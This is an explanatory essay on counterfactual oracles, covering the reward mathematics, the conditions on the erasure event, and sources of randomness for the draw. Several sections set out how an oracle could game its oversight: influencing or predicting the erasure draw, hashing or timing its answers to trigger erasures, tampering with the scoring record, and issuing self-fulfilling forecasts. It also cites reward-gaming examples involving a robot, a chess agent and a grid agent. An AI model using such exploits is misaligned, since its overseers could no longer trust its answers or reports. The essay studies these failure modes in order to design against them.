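# Why the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends on an erasure event it cannot influence

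## How a counterfactual oracle works

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that can answer questions and has no other channel to the world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined the term this way and found that even this narrow design is hard to control. Oracles are appealing because they could answer questions such as what next week's stock prices will be, what illness a patient has, or which climate policy to adopt. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) notes that such a system does not affect the world directly and does no long-term planning.

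An oracle still affects the world indirectly, because people act on its answers. If it earns reward for accurate answers, it therefore has some reason to prefer answers that make people behave predictably. In 2017 the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove that reason. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only in rare episodes in which nobody reads its answer. People can read its answers in the remaining episodes, which earn it no reward.

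### Steering events by answering

Suppose an oracle predicts that a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. If investors trust the oracle enough, they sell, the company goes bankrupt, and the prediction turns out to be correct. Everitt and colleagues use this example to show that the oracle would receive its full reward for a collapse it caused. A prediction that comes true because people read it and act on it is called self-fulfilling. It need not be a lie, at least in the ordinary sense, since it is accurate by the time anyone checks it.

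The effect can also occur when readers are not gullible. In the essay *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong imagines the owner of a company with a yearly profit of $100,000 who asks a smart AI to predict next year's profit. The AI predicts zero. The owner reasons that the AI has foreseen some disaster and closes the business, so the profit is zero. Closing the business is a sensible response to a forecaster with a good record.

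Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the puzzle to a debate that began in the 1920s among economists and philosophers over whether anyone can publicly predict social events. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a public prediction can remain correct after it is announced. Their proofs don't determine which prediction the forecaster will announce when several would remain correct.

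In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if a supposed AI had predicted that the player would take box B alone, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. The predictions were actually fixed, with some players shown "both boxes" in every round and the rest shown "box B alone". Over the five rounds, the predictions still became more accurate, rising from 50.7% to 59.2%, because players who kept seeing "both boxes" increasingly took both. The stakes were a few dollars and nobody was optimising the predictions, so the result is evidence about how readers respond, not about oracles. It does show that predictions can become more accurate without any improvement in forecasting.

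### Why an ordinary accuracy reward fails

A proper scoring rule is the usual way to reward a forecaster for honesty. A scoring rule S is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and it is proper if the forecaster's expected score is highest when the forecast matches what the forecaster expects. For a quantity such as a price or a profit, the simplest case is the quadratic score, S(f, o) = −(f − o)², where o is the oracle's answer and f is the outcome that the scoring system records. The further the answer is from the recorded outcome, the larger the penalty.

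All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when it does. In one example, a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers consider this forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Once p is public, the true probability of a run is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% match the true probability after they are published.

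Suppose the AI's reward is a quadratic score for probabilities, which gives 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the run happens and 1 − 2p² if it does not, where p is the forecast. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82 on average, while 60% scores only 0.52. The AI therefore does equally well whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail, and worse only in the uncertain case in the middle. A forecast of 100% scores higher than all three. If the AI publishes it, a run follows with a probability of 94.6% and the average score is 0.892, the highest that any forecast can earn. An AI that maximised its score would announce that a run was certain, slightly overstating the risk.

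Better scoring rules only partly solve the problem of forecasts that influence their own outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule (one under which the honest report is the single best report), the public could react in ways that make some other report score higher. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has only limited influence, they can construct rules that bring the best report as close as they like to one that comes true. They show that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes. Even when such rules work, the forecast still affects events, and if several forecasts would come true, accuracy alone is no reason to choose the harmless one.

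### One episode, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rorke keep the scoring rule but change when it applies. Their design runs in episodes. In each episode, the oracle gives one answer to one question, receives at most one reward, and then shuts down.

1. The operators put a question about some quantity F, the outcome. It might be the price of a stock a week from now.
2. The oracle produces its answer o, which goes into storage before anyone can see it.
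3. A random draw determines whether an erasure event, E, takes place. The designers choose its probability, ε, in advance and keep it small.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero, whatever its answer was, and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, records it as f, and pays the oracle S(f, o).

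The order within the fourth step matters because the oracle receives its reward of zero and the episode ends before a reader can react to the answer, so nothing the reader does can change the reward. The choice of ε is a compromise. Each erasure deprives the operators of an answer they wanted, but the oracle can earn a reward for being right only when an erasure occurs. With ε at 1 in 100, people would read 99 out of every 100 answers on average.

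*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), by Tom Everitt and others, describes a simpler version in which a biased coin flip selects one of two modes. In "read mode", people see the oracle's answer and the reward is always zero, so the oracle could influence the world but would gain nothing by it. In "reward mode", nobody sees the answer, and a machine later gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The oracle would gain from influencing the world in this mode, but it can't, because it could only do so through a reader.

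### Why the best answer is the unread one

The whole arrangement fits into one formula. Let I_E be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

R = I_E · S(F, o).

The episodes without an erasure contribute nothing, so the oracle's expected reward is ε times its expected score given an erasure. This step takes for granted that the answer can change neither the chance of an erasure nor the recorded outcome. With the quadratic score, and writing E(F | E) for the expected value of F given an erasure, the expected score splits into two parts:

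E(−(F − o)² | E) = −Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)².

The first part is the variance of the outcome in a world where nobody has read the answer, and the oracle cannot change it. An ordinary oracle could shrink this term by persuading its readers to make the future more predictable. The second part is a penalty that disappears only when o = E(F | E). So the oracle's best answer is its honest expectation of what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

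The same calculation applies to a manipulative answer. Suppose the stock would be worth 50 on average if no forecast came out, and the oracle answers zero in the hope of causing a crash. In the 99 episodes out of 100 where people read the answer, every answer earns zero, so a crash would not raise the oracle's score. In the remaining episode, nobody has seen the forecast, so it causes no crash, and the oracle scores 2,500 points lower than if it had answered 50. Averaged over all episodes, the attempt lowers its score by 25 points.

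Armstrong and O'Rorke conclude that a counterfactual oracle has no motive to manipulate its readers into releasing it or doing anything else, but still has a motive to give them a good forecast. They treat the oracle as arbitrarily capable, up to and including superintelligence. Their argument allows this because it doesn't assume the oracle is unable to deceive people, and a more capable oracle would only estimate E(F | E) more accurately. They do require a scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate, since an oracle able to tamper with f could earn its reward without forecasting anything.

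The argument also concerns an agent that actually maximises R. Everitt and colleagues defend modelling AI systems this way because it predicts behaviour well, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to a goal, but they concede that it can fit badly when a system breaks down or modifies itself. A trained network may have learned some other tendency, in which case the formula describes the incentive its designers built but not necessarily what the network does. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start from this worry in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe earlier work on oracles as trying to get disinterested answers by containing an existing superintelligence, and they would rather train a predictor so that it is unlikely to develop preferences about the world. The counterfactual oracle belongs to the earlier approach, because it takes a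 possibly dangerous agent as given and arranges its rewards.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design in a small simulation with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people do read it, the profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. For example, company 20 makes 6 if nobody reads the forecast, but if people read a forecast of 6, its profit becomes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units.

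During training, the network's error fell to zero on the erased episodes. It did not fall to zero on the episodes that people read, because publishing a perfect forecast of the undisturbed profit raises the actual profit by 30%, so the forecast is always too low. An oracle rewarded on the read episodes would learn to give different forecasts. For company 20, it would settle on 10.5, the only forecast that comes true when published, which is 75% more than the company would have made without a published forecast.

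In the simulation, a learner rewarded only for erased episodes ends up at E(F | E), as the formula implies. The result is weak evidence about anything further, because a network this small has no concept of readers or of a random draw, and it could not influence the erasures, which were part of the program.

### An answer about another world

The persistent error on the read episodes is a drawback for users. A counterfactual oracle tells people what would have happened if they had not read its answer, but they have read it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related proposal, which is to ask an AI how likely an event is on the assumption that its output has no influence on reality. Heitzig objects that the person asking knows this assumption is false, and that if the outcome depends on what that person comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world".

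How much this matters depends on the question. In the simulation every profit rises by the same 30%, so an investor looking for the best company will still find it, although every figure is wrong. This matters much more to a depositor who wants to know whether a bank will fail after a forecast appears on the front page.

But forecasts that come true on publication can be even less informative. Armstrong's example is a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000, asks for a prediction of the amount, and then gives £1 less than predicted. The only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither figure has any connection with the cheque, whereas a counterfactual oracle would have answered £1,000,000.

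Heitzig would still ask about the world in which people read the answer, and would have the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical rule, so that it cannot choose among self-fulfilling answers. A counterfactual oracle cannot be repaired by rewarding it for accuracy in the episodes that people read, because its reward would then depend again on what its readers do.

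## What the guarantee assumes about the erasure

The case for the counterfactual oracle relied on its expected reward being ε times its expected score given an erasure. This holds only if the oracle's answer doesn't affect the chance of an erasure. Writing the expected reward without this assumption shows what else the argument requires, and how the oracle would gain if a requirement failed.

### The expected reward of an answer

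Suppose the oracle gives the answer o. Write P(E | o) for the probability of an erasure after that answer, s(o) for the expected score if an erasure happens, and c for the reward in an episode without an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, set c to zero, but keeping the symbol makes it easier to see what the zero contributes. The oracle earns s(o) on average with probability P(E | o), and c otherwise, so its expected reward is

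V(o) = P(E | o) · s(o) + (1 − P(E | o)) · c,

which rearranges to

V(o) = c + P(E | o) · (s(o) − c).

In words, the oracle starts with c, and an erasure swaps c for a score, a swap worth s(o) − c on average.

An oracle that maximises its reward chooses the answer with the highest V(o). That answer is sure to be E(F | E), the honest forecast of what happens if nobody reads it, only on four assumptions:

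1. The chance of an erasure is the same for every answer, so P(E | o) = ε.
2. Given an erasure, the outcome F has the same probability distribution whatever the answer was.
3. The answer affects neither the recorded outcome nor the record of whether an erasure happened.
4. The reward without an erasure, c, is the same for every answer.

The step from maximising reward to maximising score requires both the erasure probability ε and the reward c in unerased episodes to be fixed. Expected reward is then V(o) = (1 − ε)c + ε · s(o), where s(o) is the expected score of answer o in erased episodes. Only s(o) varies with the answer, so the oracle does best by maximising it. The constant c need not be zero.

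A small variation in c can do a lot of harm, because read episodes are much more common than erased ones. With ε at 0.01, one point of reward in the read episodes counts as much as 99 points in the erased ones. For example, if an honest answer scores 0.8 and a manipulative answer scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the honest answer is ahead by 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 in expected reward. If the manipulative answer brought 0.004 more reward in the read episodes, it would gain 0.99 × 0.004 = 0.00396 and come out ahead.

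The shutdown at the end of each episode keeps c constant. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, it removes the oracle's incentive to give even an answer that leads to its escape, which would otherwise earn the highest reward available. This works only if the oracle attaches no value to anything after the episode, which a commenter in the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* called the biggest assumption of the design. Bengio and colleagues place a similar but broader requirement on training, which must never favour a predictor because of how its published predictions affect the world.

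The next step splits the expected score into a variance and a penalty for missing E(F | E), which relies on an assumption about F. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), because nobody reads o when an erasure happens. That rules out influence through readers, but the answer could still affect which episodes end in an erasure, and therefore the kind of world in which the oracle receives its score. The equation also covers only the mean of F. The quadratic score depends on the variance as well, so the argument needs the whole distribution to stay the same.

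The assumption about records connects the score to the real world, since an oracle that could tamper with f would not need to forecast F. The system must also register whether an erasure happened, because that determines whether the oracle is scored. If an answer could make the system register an erasure in an episode where people do read the answer, the oracle would be scored while readers were reacting to its forecast, and it would have the same incentive as an ordinary oracle to make the forecast come true.

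One participant in the same forum discussion doubted that anyone could build a scoring system secure against a superintelligence, and argued that the design only moves the difficulty to that system. An oracle predicting a stock price might do best by altering the system so that the recorded price always matched its answer. People could not catch this by inspecting the answer, because the design forbids them to see it in the episodes that are scored.

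### Which way the incentive points

If the answer can affect the chance of an erasure, the oracle gains by making an erasure more likely when the expected score s(o) is above c, and less likely when s(o) is below c.

To illustrate the first case, let scores run from 0 to 1, with c = 0 and ε = 0.01. An honest answer that scores 0.8 earns 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 on average. Another answer scores only 0.5 but doubles the chance of an erasure, so it earns 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 on average, and the oracle does better by giving the worse forecast.

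*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue with the same kind of incentive. The robot is supposed to give wristbands to guests it judges old enough to drink, and it later earns a point for each guest with a wristband that it serves. It loses a point if it asks for identification, or if staff, who check 1% of guests, find that it made a mistake. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough would average about 0.50 points per guest, while giving them to everybody averages 0.99. The robot therefore gives every guest a wristband, because guests with wristbands are worth more points to it.

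The quadratic penalty −(F − o)² reverses the direction of the incentive. Suppose that F is equally likely to be 0 or 10, that ε = 0.1, and that c = 0. The honest answer, 5, is always off by 5, so its expected penalty is 25 and its expected reward is −2.5. An answer of 8 has a larger expected penalty, 34, but if it halved the chance of an erasure to 0.05, its expected reward would be higher, at −1.7. Zero is the best reward the oracle can receive under this rule, and it receives zero whenever people read its answer. It therefore gains by making an erasure less likely, whereas an oracle with positive scores gains by making one more likely.

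Designers could easily overlook this, because the two kinds of score can look interchangeable. Armstrong and O'Rourke build proper scoring rules from a formula whose simplest version is 2oF − o². This differs from −(F − o)² only by the term F², which they drop on the ground that the oracle has no influence over it. If all four assumptions hold, both rules lead to the same answer. Suppose F has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. An honest answer then has an expected score of 2,500 under the first rule and −100 under the second. With c at zero, the oracle would score higher by causing erasures under the first rule and by preventing them under the second.

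If the designers knew the honest answer's expected score in advance, they could set c equal to it. No answer could then score more than c by changing the erasure probability alone, although an answer that prevented every erasure would tie with the honest one. The corrective terms in utility indifference use a similar idea. For an oracle, setting c this way would require the designers to know how uncertain the outcome is before they ask the question, and it would not stop the oracle from raising s(o).

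In the forum discussion, one participant asked why the oracle should receive a zero in read episodes when the designers could skip the learning step. Another agreed that skipping it would be better, because a long series of zeros might teach a learner the wrong thing. Whether skipping it also helps prevent influence over the erasure depends on the learning method. A learner that averages each answer's scores over only the erased episodes estimates s(o), so P(E | o) and c no longer matter. A learner that adjusts after every erased episode, in proportion to the score, will still favour answers that lead to more erasures, because it adjusts towards them more often. Neither method protects against an answer that changes s(o) by changing which episodes are erased.

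### When the erasure probability stays constant

An oracle can exploit the erasure without changing its overall probability. In the same illustration, F is equally likely to be 0 or 10, ε is 0.1, the reward is −(F − o)² after an erasure, and c is zero. Suppose an answer of 10 raises the chance of an erasure to 0.2 if F turns out to be 10 and lowers it to 0 if F turns out to be 0. A badly built draw could behave this way if it computed its random number from the stored answer and a market figure that also bears on F.

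| Answer | P(E) if F = 0 | P(E) if F = 10 | Overall P(E) | Expected penalty given E | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | −2.5 |
| 10, without influence on the draw | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50 | −5 |
| 10, with influence on the draw | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The overall probability of an erasure is 0.1 in every row, so the answer does not change how often erasures happen. But the expected penalty falls from 25 to 0, because the oracle's answer is always right in the scored episodes. In the formula, P(E | o) stays constant and s(o) rises. The mean of F given an erasure moves from 5 to 10, although nobody reads the answer and the answer has no effect on F.

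Readers see a confident forecast of 10, but F is 10 in only 44% of the episodes they read, because some of the episodes with that outcome ended in erasure. The forecast is misleading even though the oracle hasn't tried to persuade them of anything.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives an example from chess with the same structure. A coin flip decides which side an agent will play, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the reward but not the side, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. It takes the action, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The chance of being rewarded for White's victory is still one half, as is the chance for Black's, but each reward now goes with the opposite side.

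### Unriggable and uninfluenceable events

Two definitions distinguish a constant probability from the stronger property that the oracle needs. In their work on indifference, Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, after every possible history, its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. For an oracle that gives one answer, unriggable means that P(E | o) is the same for every o. The two-world example satisfies this assumption.

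The stronger property concerns what determines the event. An early essay, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, describes it as dependence on an outside fact over which the agent has no control. Armstrong and colleagues make this precise for agents that learn which reward function they should pursue. Their definition carries over to an oracle, which may receive either a score or a constant. Call each possible way the world could be an environment, μ. The erasure is uninfluenceable if each environment has its own fixed probability of an erasure, P(E | μ), and the agent's estimate after any history h is

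P(E | h) = Σ P(E | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all environments. The agent's actions can change what it knows about μ, and so its estimate, but they do not appear in P(E | μ). An agent can therefore learn about an uninfluenceable erasure without being able to change it.

The erasure in the two-world example is unriggable but influenceable, so it doesn't meet this definition. In the environment where F is 10, the chance of an erasure is 0.1 if the oracle answers 5 and 0.2 if it answers 10, so P(E | μ) has no single value.

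Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging P(E | μ) over the agent's initial beliefs about the environments gives a total that does not depend on its policy. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, provided that the set of environments is large enough. Redescribing a manipulable process in this way does not make it safe, because the optimal behaviour stays the same. An agent that swaps its reward in the chess example would still do so under the new process.

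They also used a small simulation to measure how much an agent loses when the two properties are confused. An agent on a grid could collect money, worth 10 points, or a stethoscope, worth 1, and had to ask a parent which one was its proper goal. Its mother and father each answered "banker" or "doctor", with all four combinations equally likely. Whichever parent the agent asked, the chance of hearing "banker" was one half, so the process was unriggable. The agent learned to ask the father, who was nearer, and expected to earn 5.2 points on average. Judged by the mother's answer, which the researchers had taken as correct, it earned 2.45. An agent whose goal depended on what the mother would say earned 5.0. The comparison depends on treating the mother's answer as correct, but it shows how an agent can exploit a choice between sources of information even when it cannot change the odds.

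*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* uses the same two parents to explain why an unriggable but influenceable process is also fragile. The process is unriggable only because the agent thinks the mother and father are equally likely to say "banker". If the agent finds one parent's diary before asking, the odds will probably become unequal, and it can then choose the parent more likely to give the answer it prefers. If both parents are passing on one shared decision, the diary changes the agent's estimate of the answer, but the agent still can't influence the answer by choosing whom to ask.

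This matters for an oracle because its purpose is to have information about F. In the two-world example, suppose the oracle has evidence that F will be 10 with probability 0.8. Answering 10 now leads to an erasure with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while answering 5 leaves the probability at 0.1, so the erasure has become riggable. The probabilities balanced exactly in the original example only because the oracle thought both outcomes equally likely, and designers cannot expect a good forecaster to remain that uncertain.

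The indifference paper also contains a theorem that comes close to the oracle's guarantee. Suppose Z is an unriggable event. An agent that treats Z as impossible and maximises some reward R behaves exactly like an agent with accurate beliefs that receives a constant c when Z happens and R otherwise. If Z is the absence of an erasure and R is the score, the second agent is the counterfactual oracle, so it behaves as if it were certain that nobody would read its answer. The value formula behind the theorem has the same form as V(o).

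The theorem also holds in the two-world example, but it gives no protection there. An oracle that was certain of an erasure and knew how the draw worked would conclude that F must be 10 if it answered 10, so it would answer 10. An unriggable erasure is enough to make the oracle act as though nobody will read its answer, but the oracle will forecast honestly only if its answer also carries no information about which world the erasure has selected.

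If the oracle cannot influence the erasure, its answer can't change how often erasures happen or in which worlds they happen, which removes both ways of exploiting the draw. The other requirements could still fail. People might react to an erased answer if something about it leaked, the record might be open to tampering, and c might vary.

The property also doesn't guarantee useful answers. Suppose the operators decided an hour earlier whether to erase the answer and put the decision in an envelope. The oracle could not influence the decision, but if it found out that there would be no erasure, every answer would earn exactly c and it would have no reason to prefer the honest one. An erasure that the oracle cannot influence can also be more likely in some circumstances than in others. If operators erased answers only on quiet trading days, the oracle would honestly forecast quiet days, but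 people would read those forecasts on all other days.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* models a version of the counterfactual oracle with a read mode and a reward mode. It gives each mode its own diagram, so neither diagram represents the possibility that an answer influences which mode applies.

### How large a leak the design can tolerate

Real equipment will meet these conditions only approximately, so the size of a deviation matters. Suppose that c is zero, that scores are positive, and that a manipulative answer o′ raises the chance of an erasure from ε to ε + δ. It beats the honest answer o* if

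(ε + δ) · s(o′) > ε · s(o*), or equivalently (1 + δ/ε) · s(o′) > s(o*).

The second form depends on δ and ε only through the ratio δ/ε. A shift of δ = 0.0005, or one episode in 2,000, increases the expected reward by 50% if ε is 0.001 but by only 0.5% if ε is 0.1.

Suppose again that an honest answer scores 0.8. If ε is 0.001, the oracle gains by giving any answer that causes the shift and scores above 0.533. If ε is 0.1, the manipulative answer must score above 0.796, so it can be only slightly worse than the honest one.

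A proper score falls very slowly near its maximum, so a slightly lower score can still mean a noticeably different answer. Suppose the quantity in question lies between 0 and 100, and the score is 1 − ((F − o)/100)². Moving the answer one point away from the honest forecast lowers the expected score by 0.0001, while moving it ten points lowers it by 0.01. When ε is 0.1, the permitted loss of 0.004 allows an error of about 6 points.

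For the same reason, even the smallest leak has an effect when the oracle can adjust its answer continuously. The gain from a small distortion is proportional to its size, while the loss grows with the square of its size, so some distortion always benefits the oracle. For example, if the erasure probability ε is 0.01 and each extra point in the forecast raises it by 0.1% of its value, or one in 100,000, the oracle's best answer is about 4 points too high. Halving the leak would roughly halve the distortion.

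These figures are a reason to choose a larger ε, although more answers would then go unread. A larger ε would also make a leak easier to detect. A standard statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting that the erasure rate had risen by half needs about 300 episodes if ε is 0.1 and about 36,000 if ε is 0.001.

Counting erasures would not expose the manipulation in the two-world example, because the erasure rate stays at exactly 0.1. Operators could compare the outcomes of erased and read episodes, but a difference could arise because people acted on the answers they read or because the answer affected whether it was erased. Operators could not tell which from the outcomes alone.

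## The random draw that decides on erasure

An answer's influence on its own erasure is hard to detect afterwards, so designers have to get the draw right in advance. Armstrong and O'Rorke require only that the event have a small probability. They don't specify where the random bits come from, when they are drawn, or how the result reaches the mechanism that hides the answer.

### Changing the draw and predicting it

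For the draw to be sound, the oracle must be unable to change the result or to predict it while choosing its answer, and the result must be independent of the value F would take if nobody read the answer. The last condition specifies an unread answer because the draw always affects F's actual value by deciding whether people see the answer.

If operators seal their decision in an envelope an hour earlier, the oracle cannot change it but may still be able to predict it. If the oracle always knew the result, it would have a reason to be honest only when nobody was going to read its forecast, because it would have nothing to gain in the episodes where people did.

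A partial clue does less damage, because the honest answer remains the best one as long as an erasure is still possible. If the clue lowers the chance of erasure from 0.01 to 0.0001, an honest answer that scores 0.8 still beats a manipulative one that scores 0.5, but its lead in expected reward shrinks from 0.003 to 0.00003. A tiny flaw elsewhere in the design, such as a slight variation in c, can then give the manipulative answer the higher expected reward.

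In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an essay on supervising autonomous systems, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. The coin comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and after heads the system consults a person. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say after heads and acts on that prediction. Christiano points out that this is an ordinary conditional prediction, provided that the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land.

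The same condition matters for training. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, treats an erasure as the selection of an episode for training, and quotes Christiano on why this works. If the learner cannot predict the selection, it cannot tell training episodes from the others, so good behaviour in one group carries over to the other. A clue about the selection breaks this guarantee, because a network could learn to forecast honestly when the clue points to an erasure, while its behaviour in the remaining episodes stayed untrained.

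One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's indifference methods similarly requires that, after every possible history, some chance remains that a rewarded event has happened. In their concert example, staff check 1% of guests at random. If the robot's reward for serving drinks counts only for guests whom staff have checked, and depends on those guests' real ages, it gives wristbands only to guests it believes are old enough. The robot can never be certain that staff have not checked a guest, so it always has something to gain from judging ages correctly.

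The draw's independence from F protects the usefulness of the answer more than the oracle's honesty. If operators erase answers only on quiet trading days, for example, an honest answer can still be a poor forecast for other days. The size of the error depends on the information the oracle has. Suppose the question is about tomorrow's electricity demand, which averages 50 gigawatts on hot days and 40 on others, and one day in ten is hot. The overall average is 41. If the generator that makes the draw malfunctions in the heat and produces erasures three times as often on hot days, a quarter of all erasures fall on hot days, and an oracle without a weather report will honestly answer 42.5. An oracle with a weather report avoids this error because it can already tell whether the day will be hot. Strictly, then, the draw has to be independent of F given all the information the oracle has.

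### Before the answer or after it

Christiano's coin falls before the prediction. In the version that Wei Dai quotes, the selection comes after the learner has committed itself.

If the draw happens after the oracle answers, the oracle cannot find out the result while answering, but its answer may affect the draw. Suppose the operators produce their random number by hashing the stored answer, using a function that turns any text into a scrambled number. If the oracle knows the function, it can work out which answers will trigger an erasure. When ε is 0.01, about one answer in 100 will. For a stock price in dollars and cents, there is an 87% chance that at least one such answer lies within a dollar of the honest forecast. If the score is 1 − ((F − o)/100)², moving to an answer a dollar away lowers the oracle's expected score by only 0.0001 and makes an erasure certain, so the operators would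 hardly ever get to read an answer. With the penalty −(F − o)² the result is worse. The other 99% of answers avoid the erasure and earn zero, the highest reward available, so the oracle has no reason to choose the honest one.

An oracle can also influence the draw through its timing. If the draw uses the first number that a generator produces after the oracle finishes, an oracle that can stall can choose which number is used. Stalling doesn't help it while the numbers are unpredictable, because each has the same 1% chance of causing an erasure. But there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 numbers would cause an erasure, and an oracle that could foresee them could control the event by timing when it finishes.

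Drawing the number early removes these routes, since an answer cannot change a number that already exists. But information about the number could leak to the oracle before it answers. Operators who know that an erasure is coming might phrase the question more carefully, or a computer might load the scoring program only in episodes that need it, and the oracle could notice that less memory is free.

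A sealed early draw is a compromise in which a separate device draws the number before the operators ask the question, and nobody looks at it until the answer is in storage. To prove later that nobody swapped the number, the operators can publish its hash in advance. They must add a long random string before hashing, or the oracle could hash the words "erase" and "read" and see which one matched. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same arrangement in a proof about the concert robot. They treat the staff's decision to check a guest as a hidden variable that already has its value when the robot acts, and the event is unriggable because its probability does not depend on the robot's policy.

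Operators can also combine an early draw with a late one. They seal one random number between 0 and 1 before the oracle answers and draw another after the answer is stored. They then add the two, drop the whole-number part, and erase the answer if the remainder is below ε. This works if at least one of the numbers is uniformly random and independent of everything else. To exploit the draw, the oracle would have to learn the sealed number and also influence or predict the later one.

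### Where the bits come from

A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. It is cheap, and operators can rerun it later to check a draw. But the seed determines every future erasure, so an oracle that worked out the seed could predict them. If the oracle has a record of past episodes, each one gives it about 0.08 bits of information when ε is 0.01. Roughly 400 episodes are then enough to single out a 32-bit seed, and an ordinary computer can try all 4.3 billion candidates. No known computer could search all 256-bit seeds, but the design's safety would then depend on the oracle's computing power being limited, and Armstrong and O'Rourke want their argument to hold for an oracle of any ability.

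Hardware generators measure a physical process, such as thermal noise in a circuit. There is no seed to find, so extra computing power doesn't help the oracle predict the draw. But operators have to trust the device, because a dishonest supplier could fill it with stored numbers that pass every statistical test, and anyone with the list would know every draw. Noise circuits also respond to temperature and voltage, which a nearby computer changes when its workload increases.

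A public randomness beacon publishes fresh random numbers at regular times. The beacon run by NIST, the US standards institute, produced 512 bits a minute at the time of *Device-independent Randomness Expansion with Entangled Photons* (2019). One draw needs no more than 32 bits, so one minute's output would cover 16 episodes. The beacon is far from the oracle, and everyone can see its output, so operators cannot quietly repeat a draw they dislike. Separate groups running oracles on the same question could also share one draw.

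The numbers must remain secret until the broadcast. In 91 hours, the 2019 experiment certified enough randomness to supply the NIST beacon for nearly four years, provided someone kept the bits secret. An oracle that obtained such a stock of bits would know about every erasure years ahead.

Once the random number is broadcast, anyone who knows the erasure rule can work out whether the operators hid an answer. In *Device-Independent Private Quantum Randomness Beacon*, Primaatmaja, Ng and Goh (2025) propose a network in which a central server runs the expensive equipment, clients use cheaper devices, and each client's numbers stay private even from the server. With such a network, an oracle's operators could draw a number without announcing the result.

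Device-independent methods can certify randomness even if the equipment's supplier is dishonest. They use statistical tests on entangled particles to show that nobody could have known the numbers beforehand. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) note in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* that the later steps, which extract usable bits from the raw measurements, remain open to tampering. Their public beacon therefore records those steps in interlocking hash chains, so anyone can trace how each 512-bit pulse was produced.

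Another method uses quantum computers, as in the experiment Liu et al. (2025) describe in *Certified randomness using a trapped ion quantum processor*. A client generated challenge circuits from a small random seed, sent them over the Internet to an untrusted 56-qubit machine, and checked the replies on several supercomputers. The experiment certified 71,313 bits, enough for more than 2,000 draws at 32 bits each. The security analysis covers only a restricted class of realistic near-term adversaries, far weaker than an arbitrarily capable oracle. Aaronson, in *On the JPMC/Quantinuum certified quantum randomness demo*, explains that the challenges were pseudorandom and that the certificate relies on assumptions about which computations are hard.

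Work from 2026 tries to weaken such assumptions. *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) describes a trade-off among existing protocols, some of which can be checked quickly but need a secret trapdoor, while others need no trapdoor but take exponential time to check. According to *A Framework for Classical Verification of a Remote Quantum Processor* (2026), certification against an adversary that adapts to the whole record of the exchange needs a fresh secret in every round, which the paper's own test cannot yet provide. The oracle must not learn any of these secrets.

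*Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (2026) allows the adversary unlimited computing time but limits how often it can query an idealised random function. *Genuine certifiable randomness from a black-box* (2026) demonstrates a test that no deterministic adversary can pass, whatever its computing power. This result comes closest to Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumption about the oracle, although a device that produced truly random numbers and then leaked them could still pass.

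### From the bits to the hidden answer

The certificate for the random bits does not cover the steps that turn them into a decision about erasure. A program compares the bits with a threshold and sends a command to the storage system, and a lock then opens or stays shut.

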